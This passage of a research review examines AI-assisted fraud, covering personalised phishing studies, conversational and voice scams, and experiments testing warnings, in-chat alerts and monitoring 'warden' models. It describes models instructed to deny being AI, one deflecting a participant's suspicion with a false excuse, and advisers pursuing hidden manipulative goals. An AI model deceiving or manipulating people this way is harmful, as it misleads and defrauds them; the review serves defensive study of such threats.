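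These costs matter more to a fraudster than the exact size of the effect. The like-for-like comparison suggests that sending 1,000 people like those in Braunschweig a personalised email instead of a generic one would produce about 45 more clicks for $30, or roughly 67 cents per extra click. The human researcher was more than twice as persuasive as the models, but needed about 29 minutes of skilled work for every click. That time would still be worth spending on one valuable target, but a model is the obvious choice for a fraudster targeting thousands of ordinary people.

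Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation can make phishing up to 50 times as profitable, but they had to guess how often a click leads to a payment. Their guesses ranged from 0.6% to 7.9%, based on how often visitors to legitimate websites become customers, and they assumed each victim would pay $136. With the middle guess of 2.35%, a fraudster in a low-wage country would need about 10,000 targets to recover the cost of building the system.

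That calculation also uses the volunteers' click rate of 54%. With the 10.4% from Braunschweig and everything else unchanged, the fraudster would need about 84,000 targets, and with the lowest guess would lose money on every email. But the model includes a minute of human work per email, which accounts for most of the running cost, so a fully automated system would do better. The estimates depend too heavily on their assumptions to predict how much fraud will grow, but they show that the number of people who pay after clicking matters at least as much as the number who click.

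### When personal details backfire

A personal detail helps a fraudster only if it fits the recipient. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Engineered Persuasion* with 180 working adults in the United States. Participants described their jobs, then judged phishing emails that GPT-4o had written for them. Each person saw eight emails, two at each of four levels of detail. The first level used only the name of the workplace. The second added the person's name and job title, the third added their duties, and the fourth added a colleague's first name and a project they shared.

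| Level of detail | Convincingness (0–100) | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Name and job title added | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Duties added | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Colleague and project added | 64.3 | 43.0% |

On average, each additional level of personalisation raised convincingness by 2.4 points and the odds of intending to click by 28%. Odds are the share who would click divided by the share who would not, so the share who would click rose by less than 28%. From the lowest level to the highest, the share of responses in favour of clicking rose by 11 percentage points. Only the highest level differed clearly from the lowest in the intention to click, which suggests that the colleague and the project accounted for most of the increase. But GPT-4o also chose the story and the sender of each email, so these could have contributed to the difference.

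Personalisation also affected what people did when they did not intend to click. Reporting the email made up 37% of those responses at the lowest level of personalisation and 28% at the highest, while deletion became more common. Deleting a personalised email may keep the recipient safe, but it does not alert their employer to the attack.

Participants' comments show that detail can also make a phishing email less convincing. About a third of the remarks on personalisation were negative, mostly because something was wrong or vague. One email told a participant to bring their lesson plans, which they did not use in their job. Another mentioned an events team that the workplace did not have. Participants had supplied the facts about themselves, so the mistakes came from what GPT-4o added. Some emails with correct details still failed because a real colleague would have used Teams or the telephone.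 Of 62 remarks about the use of email rather than another channel, 58 were negative.

A fraudster who has to find the facts about a target will make more mistakes. Maroni (2026), in *Artificial Scams*, a master's thesis from the Politecnico di Milano, built a system that started with only an email address. In tests on people whose identity was known, it chose the right name about half the time and a topic that suited the real person about half the time. Heiding and colleagues' system, which was also given each participant's place of work or study, profiled the wrong person in 4% of cases.

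Maroni then sent personalised emails to 28 students, of whom eight clicked. Seven of the eight were among the 14 students whose email was about something that interested them, and one was among the other 14. Five students got an email that used the wrong name, and none of them clicked, though one wrote back to point out the error. The result for names could easily be chance, because five students picked at random from the 28 would all be non-clickers about one time in six. The result for topics is stronger (p = 0.03), though students whose interests are easy to find online may differ from others in how they treat email. In a separate group of 27 students sent a generic email, one clicked, but Maroni recruited the two groups differently and did not assign students to them at random.

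The Milan and US results suggest that people notice when an email gets their own life wrong. Outsiders cannot spot these errors, which limits what *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) can show. The researchers had models write phishing emails from the public Instagram posts of 200 people, but for ethical reasons did not send them. Instead, 70 people with no connection to the targets rated either these emails or real phishing emails, alongside some genuine ones. On a suspiciousness scale from 1 to 5, the AI-written emails scored 2.75 and the real phishing emails scored 4.44.

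Raters even found the AI-written emails slightly less suspicious than the genuine emails, which scored 3.11 in the same group. This is partly because the genuine emails came from the archive of Enron, a US energy company that collapsed in 2001, and other people's old office correspondence can easily look odd. The study is good evidence that AI-written phishing no longer looks like phishing to a neutral reader. However, it cannot show how the people in the Instagram posts would have reacted to an email about their own birthday or holiday that got some of the details wrong.

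### The models were already old

The larger studies generated all their personalised emails with models that were well behind the best by the time the results appeared. Heiding and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. Francia and colleagues also used GPT-4o and finished collecting data in May 2025. The models tested on Instagram posts included GPT-4 and others from the same period. Czybik and colleagues chose small open models that run on a single graphics processor because they assumed an attacker who wanted to avoid AI companies' online services. In a small side test with volunteers, ChatGPT wrote better profiles than these models.

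Newer models should be better at the tasks that went wrong here, such as telling apart two people with the same name, choosing useful facts from a long profile and leaving out what they do not know. An attacker using the models of late 2026 would therefore probably get higher click rates than the automated emails in Braunschweig did, although how much higher is a guess until someone repeats the trial. Heiding and colleagues found that one general invitation worked as well on students as individual research did, which is a reason not to assume a huge increase.

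Wrong names and invented meetings gave some emails away, but a lesson that tells people to look for such mistakes would probably go out of date, as the old advice about spelling has. A lesson about urgency might not have helped the recipients in Braunschweig either, because the few who answered a survey reported little pressure in the model-written emails. These studies all stopped at a single email, whereas a fraudster with a language model can answer when the target writes back.

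## Scams that adapt during a conversation

A phishing email can't change after it is sent, so the attempt usually fails if the recipient notices an odd sender address. In a conversation, the fraudster can respond to doubts by explaining them away, changing the story, continuing by telephone or waiting a week. According to FTC figures quoted in *Robocalls* (2026), calls were the third most common way that fraudsters reached Americans who reported fraud in 2025, behind texts and emails, but they led to the highest median loss, $1,835.

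Researchers have mostly studied phishing emails. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of phishing written by language models, lists 56 core papers, of which six deal with conversations and three with voice calls.

### From first contact to escalation

A conversational scam typically has four stages: contact, trust, request and escalation. All four appear in the FBI's description of cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost Americans a reported $7.2 billion in 2025, more than any other kind of fraud. The fraudster makes contact through a text message, social media, an advertisement or a dating app, and soon moves the chat to a private messaging service. There the victim gets to know people who seem to understand investing. The fraudster then asks the victim to send cryptocurrency to a fake trading platform, which displays invented profits. To escalate, the fraudster offers loans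 to encourage larger investments and demands "taxes" and "fees" when the victim tries to withdraw money. Some victims later hear from a firm that promises to recover their losses, which is another scam.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) describes how criminal organisations in Southeast Asia divide this work. The researchers interviewed 145 insiders, most of them low-level workers whom traffickers had forced into the job. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made contact and built trust by text. Senior specialists then took over to obtain the money. They often let victims withdraw a small sum early on, so a cautious person who tested the platform with a little money would have found that it worked.

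The workers also dropped anyone who had little money, seldom replied or kept raising doubts, because they had to chat with each target for weeks. Training may therefore have protected some people by making them a poor use of a worker's time. If a language model does the chatting, scammers have much less reason to give up on someone who keeps raising doubts.

Fraudsters reuse their stories. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) sorted 102,054 reports to the Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation, into 18 recurring scenarios, each with its own mix of persuasion tactics. A lesson on the common scenarios would prepare people for many opening stories, but not for how the fraudster replies to an objection.

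### An invented call

Suppose Helen has taken her bank's fraud lesson. She knows that a bank never asks customers to move money to a "safe account", and she has learned to distrust urgency. A man rings, says he is from the bank, and asks about a payment she does not recognise.

Helen tells the scammer that banks never ask people to move their money. He agrees, congratulates her on knowing this, and says he only wants to confirm which payments are hers. He can now avoid making the request she has refuted. He asks a few harmless questions, and she gets used to answering them.

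When the target says the caller seems to be in a hurry, he apologises and offers to ring back the next day. The delay removes the warning sign she was taught to look for, and when he rings again, he is someone she has already spoken to. She asks how she can be sure he works for the bank, and he sends a text message that appears to confirm his name. The message seems like independent evidence, although he controls both the call and the text. When he makes his request, it is small and fits everything they have discussed.

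Helen's objections were all sensible, but the caller learned from each one what to change. He could not have responded if she had hung up and rung the number on her bank card, because he would no longer have been part of the conversation.

### A week of chatting with a person and a model

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a language model could do the trust-building. They had 22 people, mainly from a university community, exchange WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. Participants thought the study was about how people form relationships online and that both partners were human. One partner was a person with six hours' training in scammers' methods. The other was an AI system built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o and instructed to deny being an AI. Both followed a week-long plan based on real scammers' playbooks but kept the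 relationship platonic.

Afterwards, participants rated each partner on three standard questionnaires, covering trust between individuals, trust online and the feeling of connection. The average of the three was significantly higher for the model (p = 0.007). Its advantage was clearest in emotional trust and connection. The differences in reliability and online trust were small enough to be due to chance.

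On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app, as a stand-in for a fraudulent investment platform. The model succeeded with 46% of participants and the human partners with 18%, or about ten people and four. This is weaker evidence than it appears. Every participant had both partners, so the analysis should compare those who complied with only the model to those who complied with only the human. On an exact test, the difference is statistically significant only if all four people who complied with the human also complied with the model. The partners also recommended different apps, a productivity app from the model and a puzzle app from the humans, and some participants may just have found the productivity app more useful.

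The human partners were also amateurs who took part as a work duty, and Gressel and colleagues accept that real scammers, with months of practice, would probably have done better. Participants sent most of their messages to the model. The experiment shows that a model can gain people's trust over a week, but not that it is better at this than a professional fraudster.

The model sometimes deflected suspicion with ordinary excuses. One participant, struck by how caring its answers were, asked whether it was using AI. The model replied that it was typing between work projects, and the participant believed it. When it forgot someone's name, it apologised for being forgetful, which was enough to allay suspicion. Yet once the team revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which.

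Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. Another reason may be that the question had become much easier, since participants now knew that one of the two candidates was an AI.

### Warnings before a call from an AI

Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, tested whether warnings protect people from an AI system that makes vishing (voice phishing) calls. The 240 participants each played a secretary at an invented company and took three calls, without knowing that the callers were AI. Two callers asked for public information. The third asked for the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's password or the secretary's Social Security number, all fictitious.

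Four groups of 60 received increasingly explicit instructions. The middle two percentages below follow from the team's breakdown of failed calls.

| Instructions | Gave the caller sensitive information |
|---|---|
| Be professional | 77% |
| Also, do not give sensitive information to unknown callers | 58% |
| Also, examples of sensitive information | 38% |
| Also, the company has already suffered scam calls | 33% |

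The examples seem to have helped considerably, whereas news of earlier attacks made a difference of only three people, which could easily be chance. Someone who knows never to share a password does not have to work out whether the caller is honest. But the team ran the four groups one after another rather than assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. People in the first group may also have thought that giving out the chief executive's number was part of the job. That explanation fits passwords less well, and 35 of the 80 people the system asked for a password disclosed it.

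Of the 116 people who disclosed nothing, 48 neither agreed nor plainly refused. They suggested that the system speak to a colleague or email the company, and it usually hung up. These suggestions worked partly because the team had instructed the system not to insist too much. A real fraudster could ring back the next day and claim to have spoken to the colleague.

Longer calls were less likely to succeed, and Figueiredo and colleagues suggest this is because people had more time to notice the deception. However, the system was designed to end a call once it succeeded, so successful calls would tend to be short anyway. The result does not show that keeping a fraudster talking is safe.

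The team estimated that a successful call cost between $0.50 and $1.16. Because the system used GPT-4 Turbo, which is now several generations old, the disclosure rates are weak evidence of what current models could do. They also come from people who were protecting an imaginary company's secrets rather than their own savings.

### What dialogue and personal details add

None of these experiments compared an adaptive conversation with a fixed message. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) offers the nearest comparison. It reports nine Google DeepMind studies with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. In the finance task, participants divided an imaginary sum between two invented funds. Some then discussed the choice with Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to favour one fund, while others read one-sided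 information cards. Everyone could then keep a bonus of about a dollar or stake it on their chosen strategy.

People who had talked to the model were more likely to stake money than people who had read the cards. In similar tasks about public policy and health supplements, the conversation did not significantly increase the share who gave up part of their bonus. So dialogue sometimes affects what people do with real money, but what they do with a dollar is a poor guide to what they would do with their savings.

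Akbulut and colleagues also compared two versions of the model, one told to use manipulative tactics such as fear, guilt and false urgency, and the other told to pursue the same hidden goal without deceiving anyone. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the manipulative version's replies contained such tactics, compared with 8.8% of the other's, but the two were about equally persuasive. In the finance task, the manipulative version more often strengthened a preference that people already had, but did not get significantly more of them to stake money. If fraud works similarly, a lesson on spotting pressure would not help people recognise a patient, helpful fraudster who applies very little.

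Studies disagree about how much personalisation adds to persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues report that Hackenburg's team found only small effects from tailoring a model's political arguments to the listener, and that the amount of factual information mattered more. Matz's team found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were clearly more persuasive. The two teams defined personalisation differently, which may explain some of the disagreement.

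We can infer little about fraud from either result. Someone who changes their mind about a policy loses nothing by it, and changing a political attitude is much easier than obtaining a payment. Scammers also use personal facts for a different purpose. A caller who mentions the customer's branch and last payment is trying to convince the customer that he works for the bank, not to make a better argument. The personalised phishing emails in Braunschweig, which did raise the click rate, are closer to this use.

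### Cloned and synthetic voices

A familiar voice is stronger proof than a familiar fact, and people are poor at detecting cloned voices. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Barrington and colleagues, who cloned voices with a commercial system. Listeners thought the clone and the real speaker were the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated about 60% of the time. For someone with no bias towards either answer, that is a discrimination score (d') of about 0.5, not far above guessing.

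In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 listeners heard the opening seconds of scam calls in 16 clips, half read by people and half by synthetic voices. They labelled only 37.5% correctly. "Unsure" answers counted as wrong, so 50% is not the right benchmark, although Bhatti and colleagues describe the result as worse than random guessing. A better measure is d', which reflects how well listeners could distinguish the two kinds of voice, and it was close to zero. The nine listeners who had attended cybersecurity training averaged about 6.4 correct answers, compared with 6.0 for the whole group.

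Many listeners took pauses and "um" as signs of a human speaker. The team had written the same hesitations into the scripts for both kinds of voice, so training in spotting hesitations would not have helped listeners tell the voices apart.

The experiment used only two human speakers and two synthetic voices, so it cannot show how well people do with voices in general. The synthetic voices also didn't imitate anyone, so the experiment does not test whether a mother would recognise a copy of her son's voice. But most impostors do not need to sound like anyone the victim knows. According to AARP's *AI Makes It Next to Impossible to Detect Scams. Now What?*, its helpline received about 20,400 reports of fraudsters posing as businesses or government bodies in 2025, compared with 700 of fraudsters posing as relatives.

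Deciding whether a voice is synthetic may be the wrong task, because the answer doesn't establish whether the call is fraudulent. Many frauds still use human callers, and some listeners in the experiment assumed that a bank would use an automated voice.

### What complaint figures can show

The FBI received 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025, the first year for which it counted them. The table compares the losses in these complaints with all reported losses for five kinds of fraud. In business email compromise, a fraudster typically poses as a manager or supplier to obtain a company payment.

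| Type of fraud | All reported losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |

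Losses from "distress" scams, in which a fraudster may use a cloned voice to imitate a relative in trouble, came to just over $5 million.

*Understanding Scam Trends and Rail Paths from Reddit Self-Disclosure Narratives* (2026) found that about 37% of AI-related posts about scams concerned investments, often with deepfake videos or other AI-made promotions on sites such as YouTube. Investment fraud may account for so many of these posts because victims can more easily notice the AI. A victim may later learn that the celebrity in a video was fake, but can't tell from a well-written text message whether a person or an AI wrote it.

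Interviews with insiders suggest that complaints could miss much of the AI use in scams. From late 2024 into 2025, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI, and all 34 said workers used ChatGPT every day. Yet only 626 of the 23,159 complaints to the FBI about romance and other confidence fraud, or 2.7%, mentioned AI. The insiders were not a random sample, and other fraudsters may use AI less, but victims of these operations would seldom have known that a model had helped write the messages.

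Complaints can also overstate the use of AI. In the listening experiment, more people chose "AI" than "human" for several of the human recordings, and a victim could make the same mistake about a caller. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) tried to count investment scams involving deepfakes from the FBI's figures, and concluded that nobody can tell exactly how many of the known complaints involved them.

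The trend is just as hard to interpret. AARP reports that Microsoft researchers analysed 531,000 fraud reports and found that scams victims identified as AI-enabled increased 20-fold between 2023 and 2025. Fraudsters almost certainly used more AI over that period, but victims had also heard more about deepfakes and may have become quicker to suspect them.

The Consumer Federation of America estimated the true cost of online scams and crimes in 2025 at $148.2 billion, of which $6.3 billion involved AI, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both figures are about seven times the FBI's. Scaling up the total in this way may correct for victims who never complain, but not for those who complain without knowing that the fraudster used AI.

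### A job offer that moved between channels

AARP published one target's account of a scam that used several of these tactics. In May 2025, Ron O'Brien, a 65-year-old communications executive near Boston, received an email about a $300,000-a-year job at a real medical device company. He applied, interviewed by text on WhatsApp and then by phone for 30 minutes, and got the offer on a video call.

O'Brien believed that both interviewers were AI. The text interviewer commented on his answers and asked for more, and the voice on the telephone responded so well that he listened for mistakes and found none. No independent evidence confirms that either was a machine. More importantly, he carried on after deciding that both were. He became suspicious because the whole process had taken only three days. He tried to text his wife that it looked like a scam, but accidentally sent the message to the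 fraudsters, who hung up.

O'Brien lost no money, so it is unclear what the scammers would have asked for. But his case suggests that teaching people to detect AI may not be enough, because he thought he had detected it and still did not conclude that the job was fake.

### What fraudsters do now and what remains a prediction

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that workers routinely used language models to polish messages, translate them and draft replies from the chat history. Workers also routinely used face-swapping software for short video calls. A minority of operations had begun to test models that helped one worker chat with several victims at once. In all these uses, a person still ran the conversation.

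There is less evidence that AI has replaced human scammers. The head of Pindrop, a cybersecurity company, told AARP that his team had listened in on a West African scam call centre for years. He said that in 2024 AI-generated voices replaced those of its 12 employees. This report concerns one call centre and comes from a company with a commercial interest in the threat.

Microsoft's 2025 fraud report, *Cyber Signals Issue 9*, focuses more on what AI makes possible than on how often fraudsters use it. According to TechSpot's summary, AI tools can profile targets and create fake online shops with customer service chatbots. Microsoft also notes that technical support scams are dangerous even without AI.

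Nobody Gressel's team interviewed knew of an operation in which a model ran the whole fraud, from first contact to payment. Forced labour was still cheaper than a model, and managers trusted only their most skilled staff with the final stage. Gressel and colleagues expect models to take over the early stages as prices fall and police raid more compounds. Models have improved a great deal since those interviews, so this shift may already have begun, but full automation is still a prediction.

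Researchers have also simulated entire scams by having one model play the fraudster and another the victim. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) used this method to study how scams escalate over many turns. The method is safe and cheap, but the simulated victim was a single generic person, and the paper acknowledges that a model cannot easily imitate real people's emotions, knowledge and options outside the chat. Tactics that succeed in these simulations may therefore fail with a person who can hang up and ask a neighbour.

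## Tests of warnings and training against language models

In a few recent experiments, people received a warning or some training and then talked to a language model or judged emails that one had written. Most of the conversations were about politics, holidays or invented business decisions and involved no fraud. Unlike tests with fixed messages, though, they can show whether a warning helps when the model can respond to what people say.

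### A warning before a political conversation

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some participants a short text just before they talked to a model. It said that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. The text forewarned participants but did not refute any of the model's arguments.

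In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The model argued against each participant's initial view, unless that view was near the middle. Without a warning, opinions moved an average of 8.4 points out of 100 in the model's direction. Across both experiments, the warning reduced this movement by 48% (95% confidence interval: 37% to 60%).

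The effect was small in absolute terms. When Orchinik and Rand pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the warning reduced persuasion by about 2 points, rather than the 4 expected from halving 8.4, probably because the two calculations weight the topics differently. Some of the 8.4 points may not have been persuasion, however. People who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again, and the model was also pushing those people towards the middle. If so, the warning prevented more than 48% of the real persuasion.

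Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the model had been told to argue, but this had no detectable further effect. The general warning reduced opinion change by 3.2 points and the more specific one by 3.5, and both estimates were too imprecise to rule out a useful difference between them.

Participants' trust in AI fell by less than a point out of 100, which could be chance. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning did not make people distrust AI in general. But every model in the experiments was used to persuade, so Orchinik and Rand could not measure whether warned people would also have resisted a balanced, accurate model. A scam test without genuine messages has the same limitation.

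The test conditions also differed from fraud. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the warning was about AI, so someone who thinks they are talking to their bank would have no reason to remember it. Participants also read the warning immediately before the conversation and had nothing to lose by changing their minds. The only money involved was a $100 donation that participants in the first experiment could direct to one of two non-profits.

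### Alerts during the conversation

Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared warnings given before a conversation with warnings given during it. They had 150 US adults plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with an assistant built on GPT-4o. At ten points in the two conversations, they had the assistant use a "dark pattern", a technique that steers users against their own interests. It might flatter the user, claim to remember the smell of fresh bread, or describe an expensive, poorly rated hotel warmly and a better one in one flat sentence. The user then had to make a choice.

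Two groups first read a briefing that defined five kinds of dark pattern, and one of those groups also wrote an example. Two other groups got no briefing. Instead, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked whenever a separate model detected a dark pattern, and a message asked them to think again about the exchange. One group could dismiss the message, while the other had to write a reply before continuing.

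| Preparation | Followed the assistant's steering | Manipulative messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Alert that users could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Alert that required a reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissible alert had a statistically significant effect on compliance. In the alert group, 13% chose the worse hotel, compared with half of the control group. Neither briefing made a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.073 for each).

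The results suggest that briefings probably helped somewhat. With 30 people in each group, the experiment would have missed a real 12-point reduction about one time in three, even before that correction, so it doesn't show that briefings are ineffective. The two briefing groups had almost identical results, and together they complied about 12 points less often than the control group. The published averages and spreads imply a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 20 points for that difference, though combining groups after seeing the results is weaker evidence than a planned test. The dismissible alert reduced compliance by only about six points more than the briefings, a difference that could easily be chance.

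Poonsiriwong and colleagues had expected the compulsory reply to give the strongest protection. They suggest that writing it may have used up attention people needed to judge the assistant's message. But they did not measure attention, and the two alert groups did not differ significantly.

Judged against the script, the dog also gave about four false alarms in 18 ordinary exchanges and missed one or two of the ten dark patterns. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report compliance only for the choices the assistant tried to steer, so their results do not show whether the barking also put people off good suggestions.

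Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues did measure this drawback in *LLM Wardens* (2026). Their 120 participants each made four decisions with an AI adviser, such as whom to hire or which fund to invest in. Two of the four advisers were honest, and the other two had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with a high broker's fee. For some participants, a second model, the "warden", monitored the conversation and sent them private advice when it detected possible manipulation.

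The dishonest advisers got their way 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. The reduction was largest in the investment task, at 45 percentage points. The warden was an older and weaker model than the advisers, which is encouraging for efforts to protect people from the latest models. But the warden also made people with an honest adviser less likely to reach the right decision, by 8.6 percentage points on average. In the hiring task, it often misidentified a fair discussion of two candidates as steering.

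The warden prevents about 35 bad decisions in every 100 conversations with a dishonest adviser, and about 9 good ones in every 100 with an honest adviser. If both mistakes are equally serious, it does more good than harm only when more than about one adviser in five is dishonest. A fraud can cost far more than a missed opportunity, which lowers that threshold, but far fewer than one in five of most people's conversations are with a fraudster.

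*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effect. In it, 488 people asked for advice from a model that was secretly pushing a harmful view, such as one in favour of risky investments. After the model's third reply, about half of them saw labels naming the kind of pressure it was using. They could click to see the exact words and the hidden incentive behind them. Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the harmful view without the labels and 3.3 points with them.

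This would be hard to match in a real warning system, because the labels came from the manipulative model's own plan, which a fraudster will not hand over. Smith and colleagues had tried using another model to identify the tactics from the text alone, but its labels hardly agreed with those of two human readers, who agreed only moderately with each other. Participants could also tell fairly clearly from the labels they saw what the researchers thought of the advice, and some may have adjusted their answers to suit. That is less of a concern when the outcome is a choice of hotel, although it cannot be ruled out there either.

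### Noticing manipulation and resisting it

People can resist manipulation without reporting it, or notice it and still be influenced. In the experiment with the cartoon dog, the median participant in every group flagged none of the manipulative messages, and 80% of all participants never flagged one. The group with the dismissible alert made better choices than the control group but did not flag significantly more messages or report more manipulation afterwards.

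Flagging is an imperfect measure of whether participants noticed manipulation, because they had to click a small icon that didn't help them plan a holiday, and in the alert groups the dog had already pointed out the problem. But the answers participants gave afterwards showed a similar pattern. Asked to rate how much manipulation there had been on a seven-point scale, the dismissible-alert group averaged 3.1 and the control group 3.5.

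Participants also sometimes recognised a tactic without resisting it. They flagged the assistant's claims to human memories and feelings more often than any other tactic, in 14% of cases, but followed 73% of the suggestions that came with those claims. People who scored better on a misinformation test flagged slightly more messages but were no less likely to comply. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people recognised that a shopping assistant was steering them but still often chose the product it promoted.

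Some of this has innocent explanations. A person may see through the flattery and still want to visit the museum. Accepting a fraudulent offer is always the wrong choice, so the gap might be smaller in fraud once people are sure that an offer is fraudulent. But they are seldom sure, and someone who only thinks a caller is a bit pushy may still do as the caller asks.

In Smith and colleagues' transcripts, people who saw a label warning that they were being manipulated carried on with the conversation in about 40% of their messages. When they pushed back, they usually disputed the advice or asked for something more specific. They challenged the model's motives in fewer than one message in twenty. Like Helen in the invented bank call, they mostly raised points that the persuader could answer. People who objected to the advice more often tended to change their beliefs less, but the link was weak,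 and those people may have been harder to persuade from the start.

People with labels also rated the model's ethics 0.85 standard deviations lower than people without them, but their intention to follow at least some of its advice was only 0.52 standard deviations lower. A test that asks trainees to spot manipulation could therefore overstate how well a lesson protects them. It could also miss the benefit of a warning that makes people hesitate without being able to say why.

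### Why advance warnings seemed to work in one case and not the other

The warning before a political conversation roughly halved the change in opinion, but the briefings before the Paris trip had no significant effect. Sample size explains part of the difference, because Orchinik and Rand had more than 3,000 participants and could detect a modest effect that an experiment with groups of 30 would often miss.

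The briefings' reduction in compliance, about a sixth, can't be compared with the reduction of a half either. People planning a holiday accept many suggestions because they are reasonable, so even a perfect warning would leave compliance well above zero. Nobody in the experiment planned the trip with an honest assistant, so the results can't show what share of the steering the briefings prevented.

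Timing probably mattered too. Orchinik and Rand's participants read a warning and then immediately had a conversation, often a short one, about one subject. The briefed travellers, unlike people who receive an alert, had to remember five definitions through 28 exchanges on two tasks, in which nearly two-thirds of the assistant's messages were meant to be ordinary help.

The political warning was about the model's motives, which a reader can consider when judging anything it says, whereas the briefing described particular tactics that people had to recognise one at a time. A warning about motives may therefore remain more effective when the tactics change, although neither experiment compared the two kinds of warning directly.

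The tasks also differed. In the political conversations, the model openly disagreed with an opinion people already held, whereas the travellers had no fixed view about hotels and wanted help. The outcome measures differed too. A 100-point scale can record a slight hesitation, but a choice between two hotels changes only if the hesitation is strong enough. People can also adjust an opinion rating more easily to please the researcher, and someone who has just read a warning about persuasion may not want to admit having been persuaded.

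Fraud is more like the Paris trip. The fraudster usually seems helpful, the target has no settled opinion about the supposed investment or refund, and the outcome that matters is whether the target acts. The target will also probably have received the warning much longer before the attempt. An advance warning that halves opinion change in politics should therefore do less against a patient fraudster.

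### Practice on phishing emails written by GPT-4

Tests of training against AI-written scams have been less rigorous than tests of warnings. In *Training Users Against Human and GPT-4 Generated Social Engineering Attacks* (Malloy, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025), 207 people sorted phishing emails from genuine ones, judging 10 without feedback, then 40 with feedback, and then 10 more without. Each person saw only one of four kinds of email. Either human experts or GPT-4 had written the text, which appeared either plain or with a design that GPT-4 had added, including banners and logos.

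Accuracy rose by 10.4 percentage points among people who saw emails that GPT-4 had both written and designed, but by 1.5 points among those who saw human-written text in a GPT-4 design. This was the only significant difference between groups. Malloy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's safety training may have kept it from writing convincing phishing. Newer models write better, so the result is no reason to think that people will easily learn to spot AI-written phishing.

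Every group received the training, so it is also hard to know how much of the improvement came from it. Malloy and colleagues excluded the participants whose accuracy had improved least or fallen most. They had set this rule in advance, but it still raises the average gain. Everyone practised and was tested on the same kind of email, so the experiment measured only near transfer. It does not show whether training on old, human-written phishing prepares staff for AI-written phishing.

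Participants who believed AI had written more of the emails called more of them phishing and did worse on genuine ones. Training that stresses fraudsters' use of AI could strengthen this habit just as ordinary companies and colleagues are using AI to write their emails. In signal detection terms, it would shift response bias (c) without improving discrimination (d').

The same research programme has since collected data from 417 people who judged emails in eight versions of the training. Four of the versions included a chatbot that explained people's mistakes. *You Got Phished!* (2025) analyses the chats, but only for correlations between what people discussed and how well they did.

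Other recent studies are less relevant to the problem than they first appear. *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (Qu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested a training system on 51 students. Average scores on a multiple-choice quiz were 93 after the system's lesson, 85 after a commercial lesson and 82 after no lesson. The quiz measured knowledge, and nobody faced an attack. *Improving Phishing Resilience with AI-Generated Training* (Greco, Desolda and colleagues, 2025) found learning gains among 480 people, but the AI wrote the lessons, not the scams. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), 30 people took a short course before sorting realistic synthetic workplace emails. The course taught them to look for grammatical errors, but the emails contained few.

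The most impressive figures come from Hoxhunt, a company that sells training. In 2023, it compared simulated phishing emails written by people with ones written by ChatGPT. SiliconANGLE (2023) reports that over 14% of less trained users failed the tests, compared with 2% to 4% of experienced users, and that the pattern held for both kinds of email. But experience was not randomly assigned, and experienced users had also had more time to learn what the company's test emails look like. The randomised trial at UC San Diego Health found a far smaller difference.

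### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No known experiment has trained people to recognise scams and then compared them with an untrained group on scams that were tailored to each person or that adapted to their replies. The conversational lessons, such as ScamPilot, ended in fixed tests, and the trial of personalised phishing in Braunschweig had no untrained group. In September 2026, Francia and colleagues still listed comparing generic training with job-specific training as a next step for researchers.

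Figueiredo and colleagues came closest with their automated calls to people playing secretaries, but they tested instructions rather than training and did not assign people at random. Wachowiak and colleagues did use random assignment. In half of the dishonest conversations, the adviser had the participant's personality scores and answers about their experience with investing, programming and chatbots. These details did not make the adviser significantly more persuasive. The estimated effect on its success ranged from a 19-point decrease in one task to a 20-point increase in another, so the experiment provides little evidence about personalisation. Personality scores are also a poor substitute for details such as the name of someone's bank. The warden was there to help throughout, whereas a trained person faces the fraudster alone.

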